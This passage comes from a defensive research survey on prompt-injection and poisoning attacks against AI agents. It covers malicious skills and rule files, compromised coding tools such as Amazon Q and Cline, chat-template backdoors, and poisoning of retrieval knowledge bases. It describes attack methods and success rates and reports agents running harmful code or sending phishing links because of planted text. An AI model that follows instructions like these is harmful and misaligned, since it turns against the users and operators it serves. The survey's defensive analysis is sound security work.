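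Isolated browsing addresses that case. NVIDIA recommends running fully autonomous agents on a separate virtual machine with limited network access and little company or user data, and considers a container on the developer's own computer a weaker substitute. In Zychlinski's test, an agent on a machine without the key could not have given it up. Browsing while logged out of all accounts has a similar benefit. Neither measure stops a page from slanting the agent's answer, because the answer has to leave the isolated machine to reach the user.

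The defence specific to cloaking is to fetch a page twice, once as the agent and once as a browser, and to flag text that appears only in the agent's copy. Chen and colleagues recommend this for AI search services. The difficulty is that pages change between visits anyway, as headlines and advertisements rotate. Their method therefore fetches the page as a browser at least twice to learn how much it changes by itself. With $A$ for the agent's copy and $B_1$ and $B_2$ for two browser copies, it calculates

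$$\Delta = \min\big(\delta(B_1, A),\ \delta(B_2, A)\big) - \delta(B_1, B_2)$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical text to 1 for texts with no five-word sequence in common. Suppose that a news page's two browser copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, then $\Delta$ is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05 that the researchers used. If it differs by 0.40, then $\Delta$ is 0.30 and the page is suspicious.

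This measure alone would miss most injections, because adding 40 words to an unchanging 2,000-word page produces a $\Delta$ of only about 0.02. The researchers therefore also count the words in sentences found only in the agent's copy, subtract the page's normal turnover, and flag the page if more than about 8 to 16 words remain. On test pages, the combined method found 97% of the differences they planted. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of real sites when the extra visitor was just another browser, compared with 7.2% for a simple comparison of two copies.

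The second visit should come from a different network and from software that behaves like a normal browser. If it comes from the same address a moment later, a careful attacker can connect the two visits and send the payload to both or to neither.

Zychlinski suggests that agents constantly vary their identifying traits so that sites can't pick them out. That would make cloaking harder, but publishers want agents to say who they are. Agents already have a reason to hide. In Chen and colleagues' tests from a university network, 61% of the refusals received under AI names disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. The researchers prefer signed identities, which would let an honest agent prove its name and get in more often. An attacker could also use the signature to tell exactly which agent had arrived, which makes the second, unsigned visit more useful. The agent needs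 to make that visit only to sites that admitted it the first time, so it wouldn't be using a disguise to get around a refusal.

Fetching a page once as a browser and once as an agent can't reveal a payload that every visitor receives, which is the usual case. Of the 77 sites where Chen and colleagues' automatic search found text directed at AI systems, 76 served the same text to browsers. When a page hides such text from people, it is more useful to compare what the browser displays with what the extractor passes on, as with uploaded files. Saving the exact text the agent received helps with both cloaked and uncloaked pages, because an investigator can still read it if the site later changes the page.

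## Add-ons, instruction files and prompt templates from third parties

A payload in a CV or on a web page works only if the model mistakes data for instructions. A malicious add-on for an AI agent doesn't depend on that mistake, because people install add-ons so that the agent will follow the instructions in them. Training a model to ignore instructions in data therefore gives little protection against malicious add-ons, and a model that ignored add-on instructions too would make all add-ons useless.

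OpenAI's ranking of sources allows for this, because users can give outside text some authority, and in effect do so by installing an add-on. But the user has approved only the add-on's stated purpose. If a calendar add-on also contains an instruction to copy out passwords, that instruction is still a prompt injection, because the user never asked for it. The model has to distinguish it from legitimate instructions that have the same author, format and rank.

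### What agents load as instructions

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, often with small programs to help carry it out. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and competing agents now support them too. According to the blogger nlx64, an agent reads only each skill's short description at startup and loads the full instructions when a task matches. *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists three places for malicious content: the instructions, the bundled programs, and the description, where it can bias which skill the agent picks.

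A project rule file, often called AGENTS.md, contains standing instructions for any agent that works in a code repository. According to Google Cloud, these files can influence which tools an agent uses, which files it trusts and what it does automatically, so they can be dangerous without containing any exploit code. Developers reuse them across projects, which can spread a payload much as a poisoned document template does. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports on agents that ran malware because of a rogue AGENTS.md file.

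A model learns what a tool does and when to call it from the tool's description. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the tool often runs on someone else's server, and the server's operator can rewrite the description after the user has approved the tool.

A prompt template is a request with blanks to fill in. People copy these templates from colleagues or online libraries. A chat template is a small program packaged with an open-weight model. It turns a conversation into a sequence of text and role markers in the format the model was trained on.

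| Component | Who writes it | When it loads | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Anyone who publishes one | The description at startup, the rest when a task matches | Until someone removes it | The marketplace, if it has a review process |
| Project rule file | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | When an agent starts work in the project | As long as it stays in the repository | The project's maintainers |
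| Tool description | The tool's developer or the server's operator | When the agent connects to the tool | Until someone disconnects the tool, though the wording can change | Often only the person who connects it |
| Prompt template | Whoever shares it | Each time someone uses it | As long as someone keeps a copy | The person who copies it |
| Chat template | The model's developer, or whoever repackages the model | Every time the model runs | As long as the model file is in use | Usually nobody |

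ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions a malicious skill injects into an agent's memory file can remain after the skill is removed, so anyone investigating such a skill has to read the memory file too.

### A test of 1,070 poisoned skills

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, measured how often coding agents carry out harmful actions contained in a skill. They assumed an attacker who can publish a skill in a public marketplace but can't see the user's requests or the operator's instructions. They also assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill, so their results cover only the last two steps of the delivery chain. They acknowledge that an agent with hundreds of skills might rarely pick the poisoned one.

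They first tried plainly commanding the agent to do something harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, carried out none of these commands in 1,070 attempts. The main attack replaced the commands with harmful example code and configuration files, which skills often include and agents tend to copy and run. The 1,070 skills covered 15 kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to changing where a computer gets its software. The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of agent and model, each time with a routine request to process a file.

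| Agent | Model | Ran harmful code | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ended in a technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
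| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

Codex's result in the fourth column, the best of those listed, is misleading because most Codex trials ended in errors such as timeouts, which the percentages count as failed attacks. In the 417 trials that finished, Codex wrote or ran harmful code about 30% of the time.

The software around the model greatly affected how often harmful code ran. GLM-4.7 ran it in 2.4% of trials in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands. Claude Code checks permissions and restricts which folders the agent can use, while the OpenHands setup relied on the model alone.

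Qu and colleagues conclude that these protections are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Their table doesn't support this. Sonnet ran harmful code 25 times in Claude Code and 115 times in OpenHands. Most of the additional cases must have been skills for which Sonnet had written the harmful code in Claude Code but not run it. Claude Code's checks plausibly prevented it from running the code, but the two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

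The models also had different weaknesses. Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its harmful code, and only 17 got all three to at least write it. Having a different model check the first one's work might therefore stop many of these attacks, though Qu and colleagues didn't test this.

Vendors confirmed all four weaknesses reported to them and fixed two. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as executable instructions without asking for separate permission. The OpenHands team added a warning to the operator's instructions that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had worked before. The result is promising, but three cases are very few. A blanket warning also can't apply to a skill that the user wants the agent to follow.

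Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August study in which Yang and colleagues used 2,826 malicious skill files. Those attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI, while Qu and colleagues' skills led to harmful code in 14% of trials on the same product. The two studies used different skills and probably defined success differently, so neither figure is a general rate for Gemini CLI. Xu (2026) ran 155 adversarial cases in *SkillSafetyBench* and also found that the pattern of failures varied with the combination of model and agent software.

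### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Real attackers have already used this route. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, and its users add abilities, called skills, from a marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and classed 341 as malicious. By February 16 it had found 824 among more than 10,700. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on February 2, also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills.

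Of the first 341 skills Koi flagged, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. Each had professional-looking documentation that told the reader to install another program before using the skill. That program was malware that could steal passwords and other private data. The instruction was an ordinary lure if a person followed it and a prompt injection if the agent did. Koi doesn't separate these cases in its count or say how many victims there were.

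Estimates for other marketplaces are far lower. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two sites that index skills on GitHub. An automated search for suspicious patterns selected 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords for it to steal, then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected, and the sites removed them all. More than half of the 157 came from a single attacker who imitated well-known brands.

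Liu and colleagues did not run the other 94,093 skills, so 157 is a minimum. The gap between their figure and Koi's probably reflects both the stricter test and the campaign against ClawHub. Repeated uploads also inflate some counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but it counted a skill again each time someone republished it under another name.

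Most of these attacks rely on ordinary malicious programs and would have been recognisable before language models existed. Liu and colleagues distinguish two strategies, stealing credentials with code and manipulating the agent with instructions. Only the second is prompt injection in the strict sense. They found that skills using one strategy tended not to use the other.

Unit 42 found two clear examples of this on ClawHub between February and May 2026. One skill offered advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. Its instructions made the agent fetch a product list from a site the publisher controlled and always give the user the publisher's referral links. By editing the list, the publisher could change the agent's recommendations after installation. The other skill got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could profit from launching a new token.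 ClawHub removed both after Unit 42 reported them.

In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered a report by security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person can download a skill many times and some downloads may predate the malicious code.

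### Two compromised coding tools

An attacker can also tamper with an established tool instead of publishing a new one. Amazon Q is a programming assistant that runs as an extension of the code editor Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that someone claiming responsibility told the outlet 404 Media they had submitted a change to the extension's public repository on July 13, 2025, obtained administrator credentials, and added a prompt meant to make the assistant delete data. Version 1.84.0, officially released on July 17, included the prompt.

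*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirms the main points, though it refers to "malicious code" rather than a prompt. AWS had given an access token in its build system more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to put the code into the repository, and the code was then automatically included in the release. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that the code had not changed any customer's systems. It replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

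The extension had more than 964,000 lifetime installs, but AWS gives no figure for version 1.84.0. The attack reached an official release of a trusted product, then failed because of the attacker's mistake. It therefore shows that a malicious prompt could be delivered this way, but not whether the model would have followed it.

In the case of Cline, another coding tool, the chain began with a prompt injection weakness. On December 21, 2025, Cline set up a system in which Claude read every new issue in the tool's public GitHub repository and could run commands. According to Cline, an injection in an issue could have exposed the credentials for publishing new versions. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, but Cline acted only when he went public on February 9. It removed the system within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one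 and left an exposed token active.

On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. The program itself was unchanged. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours and found no stolen data. The confirmed harm was the unwanted installation of OpenClaw, but an attacker with the same access could have published something much more harmful. The release contained no injected text, and Cline doesn't explain exactly how the intruder got the token.

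### Altered chat templates in model files

Companies that release open-weight models often leave it to volunteers to produce the compressed versions people run on their own computers. Most of these versions use the GGUF file format, which packages the chat template with the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that someone who redistributes such a file can alter the template without changing the model.

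The altered templates added hidden instructions when the user's message contained a chosen phrase, and otherwise behaved normally. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against one model, 69% against another and 19% against a third, but never more than 0.8% of the time without the phrase.

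Filters for web pages and user messages can't catch this payload, because the template adds it separately. It also arrives in the position reserved for the operator's instructions, ahead of the real ones, so a model that prioritises instructions by source will follow it. One defence based on additional instructions cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

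Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and removed them after the test. This was a demonstration, not an attack found in circulation. The site's security scans raised no warning on the example the researchers documented. Those scans look for malware and unsafe file structures, and a template with a few extra lines is neither. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

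A company can protect itself with fairly little effort by comparing a downloaded template with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a program that does this. Many organisations have good reasons to customise their templates, so a difference only justifies a closer look. Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates in April 2026, so the site could review each template once and then examine only new ones.

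### Signatures and pinned versions

As with document templates, a signature shows who published an add-on but not whether it is safe. Anyone can sign a malicious skill, and a trusted publisher's signature doesn't help if an attacker tampers with the add-on before the publisher signs it.

After it was compromised, Cline stopped using long-lived tokens to publish to npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. Each version now has an attestation, a signed record of the source code and build process that produced it. An intruder with a stolen token could no longer publish the way the February intruder did. But an attestation would not have exposed the malicious Amazon Q release, because the attacker's code was in the official repository and AWS's own system built it, so the record would have been accurate.

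Pinning means fixing an add-on to one exact version, so a later change by the publisher has no effect until somebody approves it. This would protect people who had installed the clean early versions of the skills in Zenity Labs' report. But Red Hat (2026) says that plugins for Claude Code, which can bundle skills and tools, have neither pinned versions nor a check on their content, so reinstalling one fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment. Pinning also delays security fixes, and anyone who had pinned Amazon Q at 1.84.0 would have kept the bad release.

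Pinning did not always work, even where it was available. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin without verifying that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still appeared valid. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reported in October that fixes existed for some versions but part of the problem remained. The agent itself has to compare a fingerprint of what it received with the fingerprint of what a reviewer approved.

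A correct pin still covers only the files in the package. AIR had shown this in June with a harmless test skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then replaced the content at the address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the traces this left on GitHub, including the original review, and concluded that the scanners could not have caught the attack because agents later read different text from what the scanners had checked. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but it sells protection against such attacks.

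AIR also counts 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that an outsider could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. The publisher's good record doesn't protect people who already use such a skill, because someone else may now control the repository.

### Review, scanning and permissions

Marketplaces now rely mostly on automated scanning. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication with VirusTotal's malware detection and a language model that reads the code. Unit 42's five malicious skills were all available while this system was running. One escaped detection because its file was larger than many scanners will process.

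Scanners do catch crude attacks. A scanner flagged 90.7% of Qu and colleagues' 1,070 skills, although 27 of the skills it missed (2.5% of the total) also got past a model's own refusals. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because most skills are harmless. Suppose that a scanner catches 90.7% of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. The share of its warnings that are correct would be

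$$\frac{157 \times 0.907}{157 \times 0.907 + 98{,}223 \times 0.01} \approx \frac{142}{142 + 982} \approx 0.13$$

About seven in eight warnings would be false. Liu and colleagues found that real tools do much worse. Even with the best method that only read the files, at least 98.9% of the flagged skills were not malicious, so the researchers ran the suspicious skills.

*Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans mark 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A warning on nearly half of the catalogue does little to help someone choose a skill. Part of the problem is that scanners don't separate malicious content from the risk created by a skill's authority. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that a skill with entirely honest content can still be risky because of how much authority it gets.

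A permission manifest addresses that second problem by listing what an add-on may do, such as read one folder or contact one website. The agent's software enforces the list, just as a phone limits its apps. Many agents have no such limits. According to Red Hat, every component of a Claude Code plugin runs with all of the user's permissions, and the user consents only once, at installation. Qu and colleagues recommend limits for each skill.

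A manifest would stop a weather skill like the one Koi found from reading saved passwords. It would do less against an add-on that misuses a permission it needs. The financial adviser on ClawHub had a plausible reason to download a product list, and recommending a product requires no permission. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, Codex stayed within the folder it was allowed to change but wrote configuration files there that would redirect later software downloads to an attacker.

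Human review is more practical for skills than for most software, because much of a skill is ordinary prose. An organisation could keep its own copies of the few skills its staff need and have someone read each one in full, including the examples and anything it links to. Agents would install only from those copies, and a reviewer would read the changes before accepting an update. Any skill that fetches instructions from an outside address should fail the review, because the publisher can change those instructions afterwards.

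## Why poisoning a retrieval knowledge base often fails

When a user uploads a file or an agent opens a page, the content usually reaches the model regardless of its subject. A document planted in a RAG system's knowledge base reaches the model only if the software retrieves it. The software may search millions of passages and give the model only the top five, so the attacker's text must outrank genuine passages on the same subject in a search for a question that someone else will write.

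Attackers still have a reason to try, because a planted document that ranks well for a question can affect everyone who asks it. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of text. One is instructions, such as to answer "Yes" to everything or to run a script, which is prompt injection. The other is false facts, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. These are usually misinformation rather than prompt injection, because the model is still answering from the documents, as the user asked. Papers often call both "poisoning", but a search system treats them very differently.

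### From a planted document to an answer

The attacker first needs a way to add text to the collection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) lists product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages as legitimate routes for outsiders to do this. A set of policies that three employees maintain has no such route, so the attacker would need an insider, a stolen account or a document that one of the three copies in from outside.

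The software then indexes the document by extracting its text, cutting the text into chunks and running each chunk through an embedding model. The model turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If extraction drops the payload, the payload never enters the index. Chunking may also separate the payload from the part of the document that matches a question, so the search can return one without the other.

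When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the software compares it with the vector of every chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

In top-K retrieval, the software keeps the K chunks most similar to the query. Suppose an employee asks how to claim travel expenses, K is 3, and the best genuine chunks score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74. A planted chunk that scores 0.71 comes fourth, so the software doesn't pass it to the model. At 0.76 it would come third and push out the genuine chunk at 0.74. A single planted chunk is therefore retrieved only if it scores higher than the K-th best genuine chunk, and the millions of irrelevant chunks in the collection make no difference.

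Many systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved passages and keeps the most relevant. The search might fetch 100 candidates and the reranker keep five. The main model then writes its answer from those five. A planted passage among them still has to influence the answer, even when the other four contradict it.

### The early success of PoisonedRAG

The first well-known results suggested that poisoning a knowledge base was easy. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) planted false facts among the 2,681,468 texts used to answer Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google. With five planted texts per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The attacker couldn't see the collection, query the model or use the search system, but did know each question in advance.

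Zou and colleagues identified two conditions a planted text must meet. The search must retrieve it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading the text. These correspond to the second and third factors of the delivery chain. The conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question would rank very well but wouldn't lead the model to the attacker's answer.

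PoisonedRAG's five planted texts are a tiny share of the 2.7 million in the knowledge base, but they could fill all five places in the model's context. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. PoisonedRAG could therefore outnumber the correct texts every time. They considered planting so many texts unrealistic because it takes effort and makes discovery more likely.

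CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, plants one text per question. The text presents the correct answer as out of date and the false answer as the latest information. CorruptRAG-AS does this with a fixed template, while CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the claim as ordinary prose. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which the researchers think is easy to get by asking the system beforehand. That works for a public chatbot, but an outsider can't ask a company's internal assistant questions.

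The 97% success rate also depended on the model. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated it with GPT-4o-mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used a different model because Google had withdrawn the original, and they attribute the lower rate mainly to that change.

### Competition from genuine passages

Most injected instructions have little to do with the questions people ask, so they rank badly in search results. Chang and colleagues put a plain instruction to answer "Yes" into 11 standard search collections, covering subjects from medicine to finance, and ran up to 100 ordinary questions against each. The instruction never appeared among the top five results. They also tried the approach of the email worm Morris II, which pads its message with harmless information about a company. In their setting,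 the search almost never retrieved that message either.

The result of zero partly reflects the choice of text, because the instruction didn't mention the subject of any question. A payload inside a document about travel expenses would do better, but the attacker would then have to make the document useful, keep the payload in the same chunk as the useful part, and still outrank the company's own pages on the subject.

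The strength of that competition varies widely between collections. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine text, which a planted text has to beat when K is 5. This score averaged about 0.64 in a small medical collection, where their optimised attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, it reached 0.82 for the questions on which the attack failed and averaged 0.75 for those on which it succeeded. The size of the collection made no visible difference, so having many documents does not by itself protect an organisation.

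More genuine documents on the right subject help defend against poisoning. For five sets of questions, Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more genuine texts containing the correct answers, in a medium and a large version. On Natural Questions, attack success fell.

| Attack | What it plants | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, with access to the search model | An instruction | 97% | 14% | 10% |
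| PoisonedRAG, without that access | A false fact | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | A false fact | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Most of the fall in the first row happened at the search stage. The researchers scored each attack's retrieval from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the search returned all the planted texts and nothing else. Prompt injection scored 0.93 in the original collection and 0.26 in the medium expansion. The model in the original test was therefore reading almost nothing except the attacker's texts, which helps explain why the attack worked there.

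CorruptRAG-AK resisted best because each of its texts is more persuasive. Its retrieval score also fell, from 0.95 to 0.40, but it still succeeded half the time. Giving the model more passages didn't generally help attackers in the expanded collections, because the extra passages included correct answers as well as planted ones.

A knowledge base is easiest to poison on subjects it barely covers, so the expanded collections should not be treated as the normal case. A popular fact may appear on dozens of pages, but a company's rule on hotel bills might appear only once, in a handbook from 2022. For that question, the original collection is the better guide, because the search usually found only one correct text in it.

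### What chunking does to a planted document

PoisonedRAG's texts were written to match a question as a whole, but a system that cuts documents into chunks never compares the question with the whole text. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of the match is left after cutting. Their signal retention rate divides the similarity of the best chunk by the similarity of the whole document:

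$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c} \, \text{sim}(q, c)}{\text{sim}(q, D)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the planted document and $c$ is any chunk of it. Suppose the document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and its four chunks score 0.26, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.09. The rate is 0.26 / 0.80 = 0.325, so the best chunk keeps about a third of the document's similarity. Nie and colleagues found that rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only at a rate of about 0.70 or more, so this document's best chunk would have to score at least about 0.56.

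With chunks of 128 characters, the median rate for PoisonedRAG was 0.319, and all 100 documents tested fell below the threshold. Two newer attacks did about as badly, with medians of 0.297 and 0.343.

However, 128 characters is about 20 words, far less than the paragraph-sized chunks that many systems use. Increasing the chunk size to 512 characters raised the median by 0.387 to 0.394 for all three attacks, which puts PoisonedRAG at about 0.71, just over the threshold. A short planted text might also fit into one ordinary chunk without being cut. Cutting therefore does the most harm to long documents in systems with very small chunks.

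The rate is also only a ratio, so a high rate means that splitting the document lowered its score only slightly. The chunk must still outrank other passages. A document that scores 0.30 as a whole and 0.27 in its best chunk has a rate of 0.90, but almost any genuine passage would outrank it.

Nie and colleagues then ran the attacks through a complete system with chunking and a reranker. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88.20% to 13.25%. They changed both stages at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

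### Why rerankers stop instructions better than false facts

Similarity search compares vectors that the embedding model computed separately for the question and the passage. A reranker processes the two texts together, which takes longer but lets it assess whether the passage answers the question. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested how reranking affects planted texts. They planted five texts per question, retrieved 100 candidates by similarity search and used a reranker to select the final five for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

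| Attack | What it plants | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | A false fact in a fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | A false fact in ordinary prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search model | A false fact | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Disinformation | A false fact, with no effort to rank well | 37.0% | 27.6% |

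The reranker's training data contained no attacks. The researchers had only tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions of the same type, as an operator might do to improve results. Accuracy on clean questions rose from 33.4% to 37.4%. A second reranker gave similar results, cutting prompt injection to 4.6%.

The 2.4% may be an overestimate. In the same experiment on MS MARCO, the system retrieved none of the injected instructions, but 4.8% of its answers still matched the one the attacker wanted. A small model gives some wrong answers even when it isn't attacked, and some of those will match the attacker's.

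A reranker judges passages by relevance and does not check facts. It is likely to rank an instruction low because an instruction is a poor answer to a question about history, but a confident false statement about the right subject looks like a good answer. This would explain why the plain disinformation, which was not written to rank well, lost only about a quarter of its success while prompt injection lost nearly all of it.

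Many planted texts contain the target question so that the search will find them. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by adding the question to every candidate before the reranker rescored them. An operator who installs a standard reranker without this step might see a smaller benefit.

### Attacks built for the whole pipeline

Three of these research teams also built stronger attacks, which regained much of the effectiveness that earlier ones had lost. Chang and colleagues added a short string of optimised words to the payload, which put the planted text in the top five search results for nearly every question in most of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but a slightly longer string usually achieved this for more than 80% of questions. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer. Optimising a text for one question cost about $0.21 with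 OpenAI's small embedding model and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the question and can send text to the embedding model that the target uses. Results varied widely when texts were optimised on a different model from the target's. Texts optimised on a small Qwen embedding model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while texts optimised on OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the eight models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test a reranker or hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, but they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

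Yang and colleagues did design their attacks for rerankers. The simpler attack requires no access to the system's models and uses a language model to write a convincing false paragraph. It succeeded 63.0% of the time on Natural Questions with the reranker in place. A version refined with access to the reranker succeeded 72.2% of the time. With one planted text per question instead of five, the refined version succeeded 58.6% of the time. Many rerankers are public, so an attacker could plausibly have a copy. A text refined on one reranker also mostly worked on another.

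Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 92.19% of the time in the complete system, compared with 13.25% for PoisonedRAG. Their attacker doesn't know the chunk size or have access to the target's models, and instead uses open models of the same type.

These results show that chunking and reranking are weak protection against a determined attacker spreading misinformation. They provide much less evidence about prompt injection, because Yang's and Nie's attacks both plant false facts. Chang's attack delivers instructions, but only through a system without a reranker. None of the three studies shows an injected instruction getting through a reranker at a high rate. Such an attack may well be possible, for example by placing a payload next to a good answer, but none of the studies tested it.

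Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model follows the planted instructions. Chang and colleagues tested this on an Enron employee's mailbox, with ten likely questions and one planted email for each. With the strongest version of their attack, the search found the planted email in at least 98% of cases. A single agent running GPT-4o then gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time and ran a malicious script 2% of the time, but it sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts 98% of the time. The phishing payload may have worked so well because sending email is a normal task for an email assistant.

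When several agents shared the work, GPT-4o ran the script in 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and received the code from another agent that it trusted. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. The retrieval figures should stay accurate for longer, because they don't depend on which model writes the answer.

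### What an outsider would know

Money hardly limits the attack. At $0.21 per question, preparing texts for 100 guessed questions would cost about $21. Attackers are limited more by what they know, which varies from system to system.

Anyone can question a public help chatbot, see how it answers and perhaps which pages it cites, and then post a review or support ticket that may enter its knowledge base. Customers' questions are also predictable. Most people who contact an airline, for example, want to know about bags, refunds or delays.

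The exact wording of a question usually has only a small effect on whether planted texts are retrieved. When Chang and colleagues had a model rephrase the questions, retrieval of their planted texts fell by less than 10% in most collections, and optimising the texts for several phrasings at once eliminated the drop. Conversations are harder to attack because many assistants use the earlier dialogue to rewrite a follow-up question before they search. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that this rewriting made existing attacks less effective.

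An outsider knows much less about an internal assistant. They can guess that employees will ask about expenses or holidays, but the company has the most documents on those subjects. Only someone familiar with the collection would know which subjects are thinly covered and therefore easiest to target. An attacker may learn which embedding model the company uses from a supplier's documentation, or assume that it kept the default. Zou and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for instance, uses a publicly available embedding model by default.

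A dishonest employee has none of these difficulties. They know what colleagues ask, can test their text on the real system and often have permission to add documents. But most document systems record who added a file, so an insider runs a much greater risk of being caught than someone who posts an anonymous review.

### Mailboxes and shared drives

Getting write access is the hardest step in poisoning a curated collection, but when the collection is a mailbox, anyone who knows an employee's address can add a document by sending an email. An attacker can also add documents to a shared drive if it accepts files from outside the organisation, as Bargury's planted policy document showed.

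The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a user's emails and files. The security group Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim Labs' announcement, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), named the underlying weakness an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to use data the outsider has no right to see.

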